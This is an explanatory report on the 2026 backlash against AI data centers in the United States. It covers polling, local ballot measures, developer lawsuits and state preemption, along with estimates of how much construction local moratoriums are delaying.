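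Republicans who oppose data centers object more to their location than to the industry. In ITIF's poll, 46% of people planning to vote Republican supported building more data centers in America to train AI, and 24% opposed it. Among people planning to vote Democratic, 29% supported it and 41% opposed it. A Republican county board that pauses data centers may therefore have its voters' support even if those voters would oppose a national moratorium.

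Most opponents have no data center nearby. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% said they knew of one near their home. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers. Opinions on noise or water are therefore less informed, but people can pay higher power prices without living near a data center.

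### Why wording changes the result

Distance has the clearest effect on opposition, because one poll asked the same people about three locations. Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) found that in September, 75% of likely voters in Ohio opposed data centers in their own community, 63% opposed them in Ohio and 55% opposed them in the United States. A fifth of respondents therefore opposed data centers in their community but not in the country as a whole.

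Support also depends on what the data centers are for. ITIF found that Americans supported building more of them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, a plurality that ITIF's release wrongly calls a majority. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. Seb Wride, whose firm conducted the survey, concluded that opposition reflects a growing concern about AI in general. Gallup's evidence points more toward local effects. When it asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and far fewer mentioned AI. Both explanations can be true, since people who distrust AI have less reason to accept the water it uses.

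Some polls make it easier to take no side. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and only about 2% of people gave no opinion. In ITIF's poll, 28% took neither side. But the University of Virginia asked nearly the same question as Gallup, added "no opinion" as an answer, and still found 66% opposed. Gallup's lack of a neutral answer therefore explains only part of the gap between the 71% opposed in its poll and the 46% in ITIF's. ITIF also asked about "a new data center" without saying that it was for AI.

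Support for a pause varies even more. In Ohio, 78% favored a temporary ban "until more information can be gathered", wording that is easy to agree with. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives 71% for an October poll by the same university. The university's written analysis of that poll does not include the figure, so the question's wording is unclear, but both results are about three in four. In the national poll that Axios reported in June, 49% supported a moratorium, 16% opposed one and 27% did neither.

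Two-thirds of Oregon voters polled supported a temporary block on AI data centers, and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for them (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*).

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 62% of 2,585 registered voters wanted local governments to be cautious about new data centers, while 24% wanted the centers encouraged for their jobs and tax revenue. The 62% does not measure support for bans, because someone who would welcome a data center with strict noise limits could also choose "cautious".

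### What divides each party

The Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Republicans largely supported data centers at first because Trump did, and began raising concerns only when their voters complained. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

Conservative opponents often want to protect farmland and small towns. Property rights can support either side, since one farmer may want to sell to a developer while a neighbor argues that noise will lower the value of adjoining land. Some on the right also distrust technology companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has attacked AI as a threat to working people, and so has Senator Bernie Sanders on the left.

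Some Republican candidates broke with the president. In August, Mike Rogers, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, supported a pause. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio backed a bill asking states to consider measures to keep data centers from raising power bills. The House passed it in September, but it failed in the Senate.

In October, Trump encouraged developers to pay communities a "dividend", claiming that unpopular data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck." Loudoun County, Virginia, ended by-right approval for data centers despite the large tax revenue it receives from them, which suggests that money does not always win local support.

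On the left, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to stop construction and upgrades of data centers of 20 MW or more. Commercial Property Executive reports that the bill also calls for protections for ratepayers and the environment, a say for communities, and fewer subsidies. Other Democrats emphasized the cost of living. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, linked data centers to affordability. James Talarico, who won in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them.

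Environmental justice groups focus on where developers build. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in Florida, said companies were choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities" (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

Building unions have divided Democrats by opposing data center pauses in Maryland and New York. A single project can also divide the party, as did the one that led to the Maine governor's veto.

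Supporters in both parties want the investment and fear that the US could lose its lead in AI to China. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, compares data centers to highways and says a country cannot lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure. This argument supports building data centers somewhere in the country, but it gives a particular town little reason to accept the noise of one, because the benefit is national.

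### The campaigns on each side

Much of the opposition is local, but some groups work across many towns. Conserve Ohio, which describes itself as bipartisan, helped write ballot language and supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed.

The Data Center Coalition set up America Connects, the industry's largest public campaign. It began in Virginia in 2024 and now runs at least eight state campaigns, including Texas Connects and Connected Georgia. Heatmap's *Inside the Data Center Lobby's Quiet Ad Blitz* reports that the campaign uses videos to promote jobs and tax revenue and to claim that new technology lets data centers use little water. Most of the videos appear to be AI-generated but aren't labeled as such, and one aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views on YouTube.

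Viewers could not easily tell who was paying for the ads. The state websites listed no contact information and were registered through a firm that keeps owners anonymous. They were presented as the sites of separate nonprofits, but there is only one nonprofit. The coalition's chief executive, Josh Levi, said developers, suppliers and "workforce voices" fund it, but he would not say how much it spends. He defended the campaign by saying, "Silence breeds mistrust, fundamentally." That is a good reason to advertise, but it does not justify hiding the sponsor, especially when nondisclosure agreements are already one of residents' main complaints.

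Political groups also spent millions on candidates. Donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An affiliate, Build American AI, spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock concludes that the money achieved little.

POLITICO counted 579 ads by candidates that mentioned data centers in competitive House, Senate and governors' races. Nearly all were critical, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them.

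### How a question reaches a local ballot

Residents can propose a law through an initiative, or petition for a referendum on a law the council has passed. A council can also put a question to voters, which may be binding or only advisory. MultiState counts 23 states that allow citizen initiatives, but local rights also depend on state law and on the city's charter, its basic governing document.

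Referendums usually target rezonings. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion data center needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge a rezoning and submitted 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Frederick County, Maryland, officials accepted 21,029 signatures against a rezoning of 838 acres, more than the 15,611 required.

Petitions can fail before reaching a vote. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

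A petition can also succeed without a public vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents submitted 700 signatures against the city's data center ordinance because they thought it was too weak. The council voted 4–2 in March to repeal it. Mayor Russell Whipple said that waiting for a public vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas the council could pass a new one at its next meeting.

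A statewide vote is much harder to force than a local one. An Ohio group that wanted a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 MW had to collect 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. All 41 measures in November were local.

### Port Washington and Monterey Park

Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the April measure by 2,710 to 1,371 (66% to 34%). It requires the city to get voter approval before creating a tax incremental district that costs more than $10 million. Such a district pays for development with the growth in its property tax revenue. The rule applies whether or not the district is for a data center, and it does not stop the data center campus already under construction in the city.

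Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved Measure NDC on June 2, which amends the city's land-use plan to prohibit data centers. The city council put the measure on the ballot after a proposal for a 49.9 MW data center led to a 45-day moratorium. The developer had already withdrawn, so the ban affects only future proposals.

### The 41 measures on November 3

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. The table combines Trapnell's account with Mahoney's list of states. The figure for Kansas and Maine was calculated by subtracting the other eight states' measures from the total.

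| State | Measures | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Bans, 25 MW limits and zoning restrictions | Charter amendments and referendums are binding |
| Illinois | 7 | Support for moratoriums or restrictions, and votes against questions favoring data centers | Several were advisory |
| Kansas and Maine | 7 together | All against data centers | Varies with the question |
| California | 1 | Ban | Binding |
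| Florida | 1 | Ban in Edgewater's charter | Binding |
| Nevada | 1 | Boulder City rejected data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area | Leaves existing rules in place |
| New Jersey | 1 | Rejection of a question backing data centers | Advisory |
| North Dakota | 1 | Harwood rejected extra reviews | Leaves existing rules in place |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Janesville required voter approval for a large project | Binding |

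Conneaut, Defiance, Sunbury and the city of Oregon, Ohio, banned data centers above 25 MW. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. A ban in a city charter is harder to undo than a council's moratorium, because the council normally cannot repeal it without another public vote. A state or federal law could still override it.

Some results were weaker than a ban. Janesville's measure covers one former General Motors site, where Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW data center. Voters can still approve that project in a later election. An advisory vote does not ban data centers or halt planned ones, although Mahoney writes that voters outside Harwood did one or the other.

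The total also depends on what counts as a data center measure. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts 45, and Ruddock says voters in 13 states decided such measures. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) includes only questions directly about data centers or written to stop one. It also counts a "no" to allowing data centers as a vote to restrict them, which is reasonable for comparing opinion but not for counting new laws.

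Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings for large developments, including data centers, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there.

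The measure covered other industries as well as data centers, though headlines described its defeat as a vote for data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, disputed that it was simply a referendum on data centers. Its sponsors, Voices of Harwood, said an opposing campaign played a major role in the defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

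By Mahoney's count, 77% of voters on these measures nationwide opposed data centers. These voters were not a random sample, because citizens started more than half the measures, and people are more likely to organize a petition where many neighbors already agree with them. But opposition was also 76% in the national exit poll, so the towns that voted may not have been unusual.

### Whether the issue decided larger races

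Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's plan for a $1 billion data center there. The facility could draw up to 1.4 GW.

Ohio's Senate race is a better test of whether the issue could decide a larger contest. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, spent millions on the issue and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned the industry in August that Husted could lose his seat over data centers, and Brown went on to beat him.

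But the university's polls show no special advantage for Brown. He led by 3 points in September and 6 in October. The Democrats' lead grew from 1 point to 4 on the question of which party people would support for Congress, so Brown was 2 points ahead of his party both times. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, had the same leads in both polls, and she won too.

Voters also had other reasons to choose a Democrat. In October, 58% disapproved of Trump, and the economy was the most common concern, followed by inflation, government corruption and health care. Voters rated Brown about 10 points higher than Husted on personal qualities such as honesty. Data centers may still have helped both Democrats, since Acton also campaigned against the build-out. These polls had a margin of error of about 4 points, so they could not detect a small effect that might matter in a close race.

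In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined data centers with AI, and a voter can have several major factors. The poll also did not measure how many people changed their vote because of the issue. In an October POLITICO poll, 46% of Americans said they did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

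Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas is also hard to attribute to data centers. She blamed Governor Greg Abbott for how quickly they were being built, but he had halted permits before the election. Voters were also worried about prices and the Trump administration.

The link is more direct in Georgia, where Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates utilities. The win gave them control for the first time since 1996, after campaigns that focused on data centers' effect on power bills.

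The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for statewide pauses. If Maine's legislature passes another bill like the one vetoed in April, Pingree will probably be willing to sign it.

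## Lawsuits and attempts to override local bans

Local data center moratoriums were most vulnerable to state law in the disputes of 2026. Imperial County, California, lost its moratorium because it could not show the immediate threat that state law requires, and Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium about a week after a developer sued. A federal judge dismissed a constitutional challenge in Nashville, but the developer could try again. A state can also override local bans by statute, as West Virginia has done.

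### The four main claims

By August 2026, a few developers had sued over bans, moratoriums or rejected applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. They can make four main claims, which lead to different remedies.

| Claim | What the developer must show | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | State law doesn't allow this pause, or officials skipped a required step | A ruling that voids the pause, often for everyone |
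| Vested right | It applied, or got a permit and spent money, before the rules changed | Review of its own project under the old rules |
| Due process or equal protection | Officials acted arbitrarily, denied it a required hearing or singled it out for no rational reason | An order against enforcement, damages and legal fees |
| Taking | The pause went too far in limiting the use of its property | Compensation, though the pause may stay in force |

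The simplest argument against a moratorium is often that the local government lacked the authority to impose it, because this depends on state statutes rather than on the project's effects. The high courts of Virginia and Pennsylvania rejected local moratoriums on this ground long before data centers were an issue.

The strength of a vested-rights claim depends heavily on the state. A first permit application is usually enough in Texas but not in Maryland.

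Constitutional claims are harder to win. Courts uphold most economic regulation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, and limiting noise or water use easily qualifies. A council also doesn't normally owe each landowner an individual hearing before it passes a general law. Developers therefore try to show that a measure was not general. In several federal lawsuits, they allege that new moratoriums expressly target them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

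### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that limits how owners can use their land can count as a taking even if the government never occupies the land. If a court finds that a temporary rule was a taking, the government owes compensation for the time the rule was in force.

The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake's clarity. A 1992 ruling had held that a government must normally pay if it permanently denies an owner all economically beneficial use of land, and landowners argued that the same rule should apply to a temporary denial.

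The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It reasoned that a court must consider the whole property, including the years after the pause ends, when the land recovers its value. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would make planning too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a long temporary ban affects an owner much as a permanent one does.

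The ruling still allows property owners to challenge moratoriums. Courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The majority was skeptical of pauses longer than a year but set no fixed limit.

Most data center developers have a weaker takings claim than the Tahoe landowners, because a pause on data centers still lets them farm the land or build something else. Suppose a farm is worth $2 million for crops and $20 million to a data center developer. If a one-year pause delays the sale and the owner could earn 8% on the money, the delay costs about $1.6 million. The landowner in the 1926 *Euclid* case lost despite saying that zoning had cut the value of its land by about three-quarters.

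Even the five-year pause in Independence County, Arkansas, allows other uses of the land. A pause with no end date is legally riskier. In August 2026, a federal appeals court allowed a Nashville landowner to challenge an indefinite hold on an apartment project. Nashville had stopped reviewing the permit application in June 2022 while it planned a road, although the zoning allowed apartments by right. The owner said the delay cost it about $200,000 a month, which would total roughly $10 million by the time of the ruling.

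In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, Judge Hermandorfer (2026) wrote that the city's hold on a permit was a final decision, so the owner could sue. A lower court had dismissed the case because the city had never formally denied the permit. Hermandorfer did not decide whether the hold was a taking, and she cited an earlier ruling that a delay must be "extraordinary" to count as one. The decision binds federal courts in Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, where many local governments have paused data centers. It matters most to the few governments whose moratoriums have no end date.

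### Pauses that lacked authority or evidence

On June 16, Imperial County's supervisors voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July, according to *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (Suzuki, 2026). That is about the 45 days California allows for a first emergency ordinance. The county presumably extended the freeze, because it was still in dispute in September.

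A court then struck down Imperial County's moratorium. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the county had not provided enough evidence of an immediate threat. The county already faced a proposal for a complex of nearly a million square feet, so a large pending project is not enough on its own. Specific evidence, such as a utility's finding that it could not supply the site, would make a stronger case. The county said it was drafting a new moratorium to address the court's concerns.

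The ruling did not allow construction to begin. In a separate case, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt found that county officials had illegally shielded the complex from state environmental review, according to Suzuki (2026) in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*. The project cannot go ahead without that review, so the environmental case achieved more for opponents than the freeze did.

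In May, Hill County paused data centers for up to a year, apparently the first Texas county to do so. The developer RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued for $100 million on May 27. It argued that the county had exceeded its powers and that the pause could keep the company from meeting state requirements for a grid connection. On June 4, before a court ruled, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the pause with a checklist for developers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026).

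County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's top elected official, still called the moratorium a success. He said some of the less honest developers had left and the county had learned of more projects. The court dismissed the case after the repeal, so it never decided whether a Texas county can adopt a moratorium. A ruling would have had broad implications for the state, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). Texas counties have so little land-use power that Hill County would probably have lost.

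In nearby Hood County, developers sued to have two data centers declared automatically approved. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in July, leaving the county free to continue its review and decide on the projects, according to Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*. The ruling did not give Texas counties the power to pause such projects.

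In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney (the county's elected prosecutor and legal adviser), rather than a court, declared invalid a 12-month moratorium that the county board had approved in May. That put the county on track to consider Hut 8's $5 billion data center as early as August, according to *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026). A state's attorney's opinion doesn't bind other counties, but a board that ignores its own lawyer takes a large risk if a developer sues.

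Legal advice can also stop a moratorium before it passes. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposal failed after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Counting only court rulings therefore understates how much the threat of lawsuits limits local moratoriums.

Some moratoriums remain in place only because they have little effect. Morgan County, Alabama, has no power to enforce its 12-month moratorium and has resorted to asking the data center's owner not to build, according to TechRadar's *Alabama town left powerless against massive new Bitcoin mining data center*.

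### Vested rights in Chatham County and Nashville

Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted its one-year pause in February, after a developer proposed a 750 MW project for cryptocurrency mining and spent $11 million on the plan. A state judge exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

North Carolina's moratorium statute is a likely explanation. Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a moratorium cannot apply to a project whose developer has already spent substantial sums relying in good faith on a valid approval. The statute also protects some applications that officials accepted before the moratorium. Another developer that had spent $11 million but had no approval or application could still lose.

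Nashville's dispute with the Atlanta company DC Blox is over a similar question. In March, DC Blox discussed a site beside the Nashville Zoo with the city's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, who at first classified the project as an office. In July, the company bought the property for $23 million and filed for permits. Hargis received floor plans on July 17 and reclassified the project as a warehouse, which the zoning also allowed.

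Four days later, the council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and passed strict permanent rules at the same meeting, according to Nashville Scene. The new rules don't allow a data center at the site. The pause lasted a little over four months, although The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) calls it a six-month moratorium.

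Hargis told the zoning appeals board in November that the city could not apply the new rules, because Tennessee law requires officials to use those in force when a developer files. Council member Courtney Johnston replied that this reasoning would protect even an incomplete application, so a developer could "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan.

On December 3, the board sided with Johnston and the zoo. Montesinos (2026) reports in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* that DC Blox cannot proceed under the old rules. The company can appeal to a state chancery court, according to *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (The Nashville Focal, 2026).

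DC Blox has a better argument than most developers because the city's zoning administrator agreed with it. But courts read the state's vested-rights law more narrowly than developers might like. In *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al.*, an earlier Nashville case about building heights, a trial court found that two zoning ordinances had given developers vested rights. An appeals court held that this was a mistake, according to Usman.

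Nashville's council also voted 27–5 in August to let the city pursue the site through eminent domain, the power to buy land from an unwilling owner, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The city would have to pay fair market value, but it could then stop the project even if DC Blox won its vested-rights claim.

### The constitutional cases in Tennessee

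DC Blox also sued in federal court on August 11, calling the pause a "targeted attack". It argued that Nashville acted hastily after the company's plans became public and violated its right to equal protection, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). The timing supports the accusation that the project prompted the pause, but that is not enough to win, because officials can discover a real gap in the rules through one project, and Nashville's pause covered all data centers.

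In October, the judge refused to block the moratorium and dismissed the suit without prejudice, so DC Blox could file again. The company had been inconsistent about which property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Owning land is a property interest, but it doesn't automatically include a right to a particular permit. DC Blox had to say whether the city had taken away its interest in the land or a right to a permit.

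Accounts differ on how much of the case the judge rejected. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave DC Blox 21 days to clarify them. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, reports that the court "largely dismissed" the suit. Another federal hearing was due on December 1. Because the judge dismissed the suit over how the company had presented it, the ruling is weak evidence that Nashville's moratorium was constitutional.

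A second Tennessee case could produce a clearer answer. ExoticRidge, a cryptocurrency company, sued Hawkins County over a ban that it called unconstitutional, arbitrary and contrary to state law, according to Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit* (2026). In July, a month after discussing the suit, commissioners passed a resolution to ban data centers and cryptocurrency mines by 12 votes, with two members absent, according to Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County commissioners pass resolution to ban data centers* (2026). The new vote could correct any procedural mistakes in an earlier one, but the ban would still be invalid if the state never gave the county the power to impose it.

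### What makes a moratorium hold

A moratorium is safest from legal challenge where a state statute expressly allows it and officials take every step and have the evidence the statute requires. Bommarito reports that a quarter of moratorium texts contain no findings, which suggests that many local governments would struggle to defend theirs. A fixed end date and steady work on new rules help against a takings claim. A pause that covers all data centers is also easier to defend than one written around a single site.

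These precautions do not help much against the project that caused the alarm, because a pause is legally strongest against projects that nobody has proposed yet. By the time residents learn of a project, the developer may already have a vested right, and a pause that respects that right will not stop it. Officials in Lee County, North Carolina, said no moratorium could stop the data center planned there, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

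### How Texas overrode local drilling bans

A state can end even a lawful local moratorium through preemption, which means that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. A legislature can preempt local rules expressly, or a court can find that a local rule conflicts with state law.

The best-known precedent comes from Denton, Texas, the city that paused data centers on December 1. Denton's voters banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas, in November 2014. The following May, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which gave the state exclusive control over oil and gas operations, and Denton repealed its ban within weeks.

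The law left cities some power over activity above ground, including noise, traffic, lighting and reasonable distances from homes. But their rules must be "commercially reasonable" and must not effectively prohibit drilling. A similar law for data centers would void bans and most moratoriums but allow many of the standards that local governments write during a moratorium.

Courts have also overridden local drilling rules without such an explicit statute. In 2016, Colorado's Supreme Court struck down a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins because it conflicted with the state's oil and gas law. New York's highest court ruled the opposite way in 2014, allowing towns to use zoning to ban drilling. Both states had detailed drilling laws for the courts to interpret. Few states have a comparable law on where data centers can go, so a developer would usually need the legislature to pass one first.

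### What states have done

West Virginia has come closest to the Texas model. Under its 2025 law, counties and cities cannot apply their zoning, noise or lighting rules to data centers that the state certifies as high-impact. The law also sends most of the property tax from these projects to the state, leaving the host county 30%. Residents therefore lose the power to block these projects locally, along with much of the revenue that developers usually offer in return.

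North Carolina limits local bans less directly, through its 2024 restriction on downzoning, while South Dakota protects local authority.

Texas looks unlikely to override local bans soon because its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium of her own. In other states, legislators would have to overrule towns that most voters agree with. They might do so if their state came to depend on data center taxes or if local pauses held up projects it badly wanted.

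### Congress and the White House

Congress's main attempt to override state and local AI laws was a ten-year halt on enforcing rules for AI models and systems. The House passed it in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July. The measure would probably not have affected most local data center bans, because a zoning ordinance regulates a building rather than the AI that runs inside it.

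President Trump renewed the effort in December 2025 with an executive order that called for a federal law to preempt state AI rules. The order said the proposal should not preempt lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress also left zoning for AI infrastructure to the states. Trump's proposed "dividend" for communities fits this approach, since companies need to win over towns only if the towns can refuse them.

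The administration has more control over federal permits and federal land. A July 2025 order sped up federal reviews for large data centers, but it did not replace local approval. That month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for private data centers and power plants. Local governments generally have much less power over projects on federal land, so a county moratorium may have little effect there.

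If Congress decided to limit local bans, the 1996 law on cell towers would be a natural model. It lets local governments decide where towers go but doesn't let them prohibit wireless service altogether. They must also rule on applications within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal. Similar rules for data centers would make permanent bans and long moratoriums vulnerable to legal challenge, but local governments could still set noise limits or require a public hearing.

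## Effects on AI data center construction

As of October 2026, local moratoriums were likely to delay about 2.3 GW of planned US data centers, according to an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by Tom's Hardware. The firm expects companies to bring 38 GW online in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at an even pace. Data centers due in 2028 or later are at greater risk, especially from statewide halts, and local opposition has already stopped many early proposals.

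### What the October audit found

SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to investors, chip companies and hyperscalers, reviewed the data centers planned in areas with a moratorium and judged that the moratoriums would probably delay only three of them. Those three projects make up 11% of the roughly 21 GW of capacity planned in these areas.

SemiAnalysis' forecasts come from its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 data centers. The model counts the power available to the computers but excludes cooling, so its totals are lower than the same sites' demand on the grid. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that software agents search thousands of local, state and utility websites for filings, which the firm compares with satellite images. In December 2025, an image of a New Jersey data center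 built for Nebius showed that half the chillers for its first 50 MW were not yet in place, almost three months after the developer had called delivery imminent.

SemiAnalysis found that most moratoriums do not affect data center projects because they apply to other sites, other permits or other times. Many are in places where nobody is close to building. By April 2026, Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White counties in Indiana had moratoriums but no data centers, only early-stage proposals. Data Center Watch reports that Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause in June before any developer had proposed a project.

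A moratorium may not stop projects that already have the approvals it suspends or a legal right to continue. The developer of a 750 MW project in Chatham County, North Carolina, argued that a county zoning permit had confirmed its use of the land, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A judge later exempted the project from the county's pause.

A moratorium may also expire before a project needs the approval it suspends. For example, a one-year moratorium adopted in July 2026 should not affect a campus that needs its building permit in late 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the capacity in restricted areas either had legal protection or would not need the suspended approval until the moratorium expired. The latter depends on moratoriums ending on schedule, and places such as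 DeKalb County, Georgia, and Lexington, Kentucky, have extended theirs.

### What the 2.3 GW leaves out

The audit excludes the halt on environmental permits that was in force in October in Texas, the largest US market for new data centers. It may also exclude New York's order. SemiAnalysis estimates that that order has delayed nearly 1 GW (cited in Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). That is about a tenth of the data center demand in the state's interconnection queue. If the audit covers only local measures, its figure and the New York estimate add up to about 3.3 GW.

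In September, SemiAnalysis expected restrictions to delay 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW. By mid-November, it had added a 5.8 GW delay to its forecast for US data centers due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It also lowered its 2028 forecast because of regulatory setbacks. Data centers can be late for many reasons, so the 5.8 GW is not an updated count of moratorium delays, but it does make the October figure a poor guide to total delays.

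The audit also provides little information about projects that SemiAnalysis considers unlikely. The firm counts less than 5 MW of planned capacity in Maine, yet Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW because it would have stopped one at a former mill. The firm's model apparently excludes that project. This is reasonable for a forecast of what companies will build, but a town would still consider the cancellation of a promised data center a loss.

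SemiAnalysis sells its project-level data, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgments. But its customers use its forecasts to make investments, which gives it a commercial reason to be right, and it has both predicted and disputed delays.

### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

Counts of disrupted projects suggest a much larger effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, more than in any earlier quarter. The table also includes Data Center Watch's figures for two other quarters, taken from Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A separate count comes from Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

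| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | At least 25 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch, in Axios | April–June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $96 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
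| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | Likely delayed by a moratorium | 3 | 2.3 GW |

These dollar figures are hard to convert into computing capacity. The 500 MW project in Genesee County, New York, would cost about $39 billion per gigawatt, while the 800 MW proposal in Janesville, Wisconsin, would cost $10 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $130 billion would pay for between 3 and 13 GW. The range is probably so wide because some developers include the computers in the price and others don't.

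Data Center Watch also counts projects blocked without a moratorium, such as by a rezoning refusal, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after a crowded hearing. In St. Joseph County, Indiana, the county council rejected a data center partly because of concerns about water. Data Center Watch's figures for the two 2026 quarters add up to $198 billion, but a project delayed in both quarters could be counted twice, and delayed projects may still open.

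The total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, even though more places were adopting moratoriums. Developers may have begun to avoid hostile areas, or the first quarter may have included a few unusually expensive projects.

Heatmap found that nearly 100 data center projects faced some opposition in 2025. If these included all 25 projects canceled that year, about a quarter of the contested projects were canceled. That share could rise because some disputes were still unresolved.

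### Why 2027 is safer than 2028

The audit and the cancellation counts are compatible because most canceled projects were years from opening. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, and the political decisions usually come early. By the time workers install cooling equipment, the developer normally has zoning approval and most of its permits.

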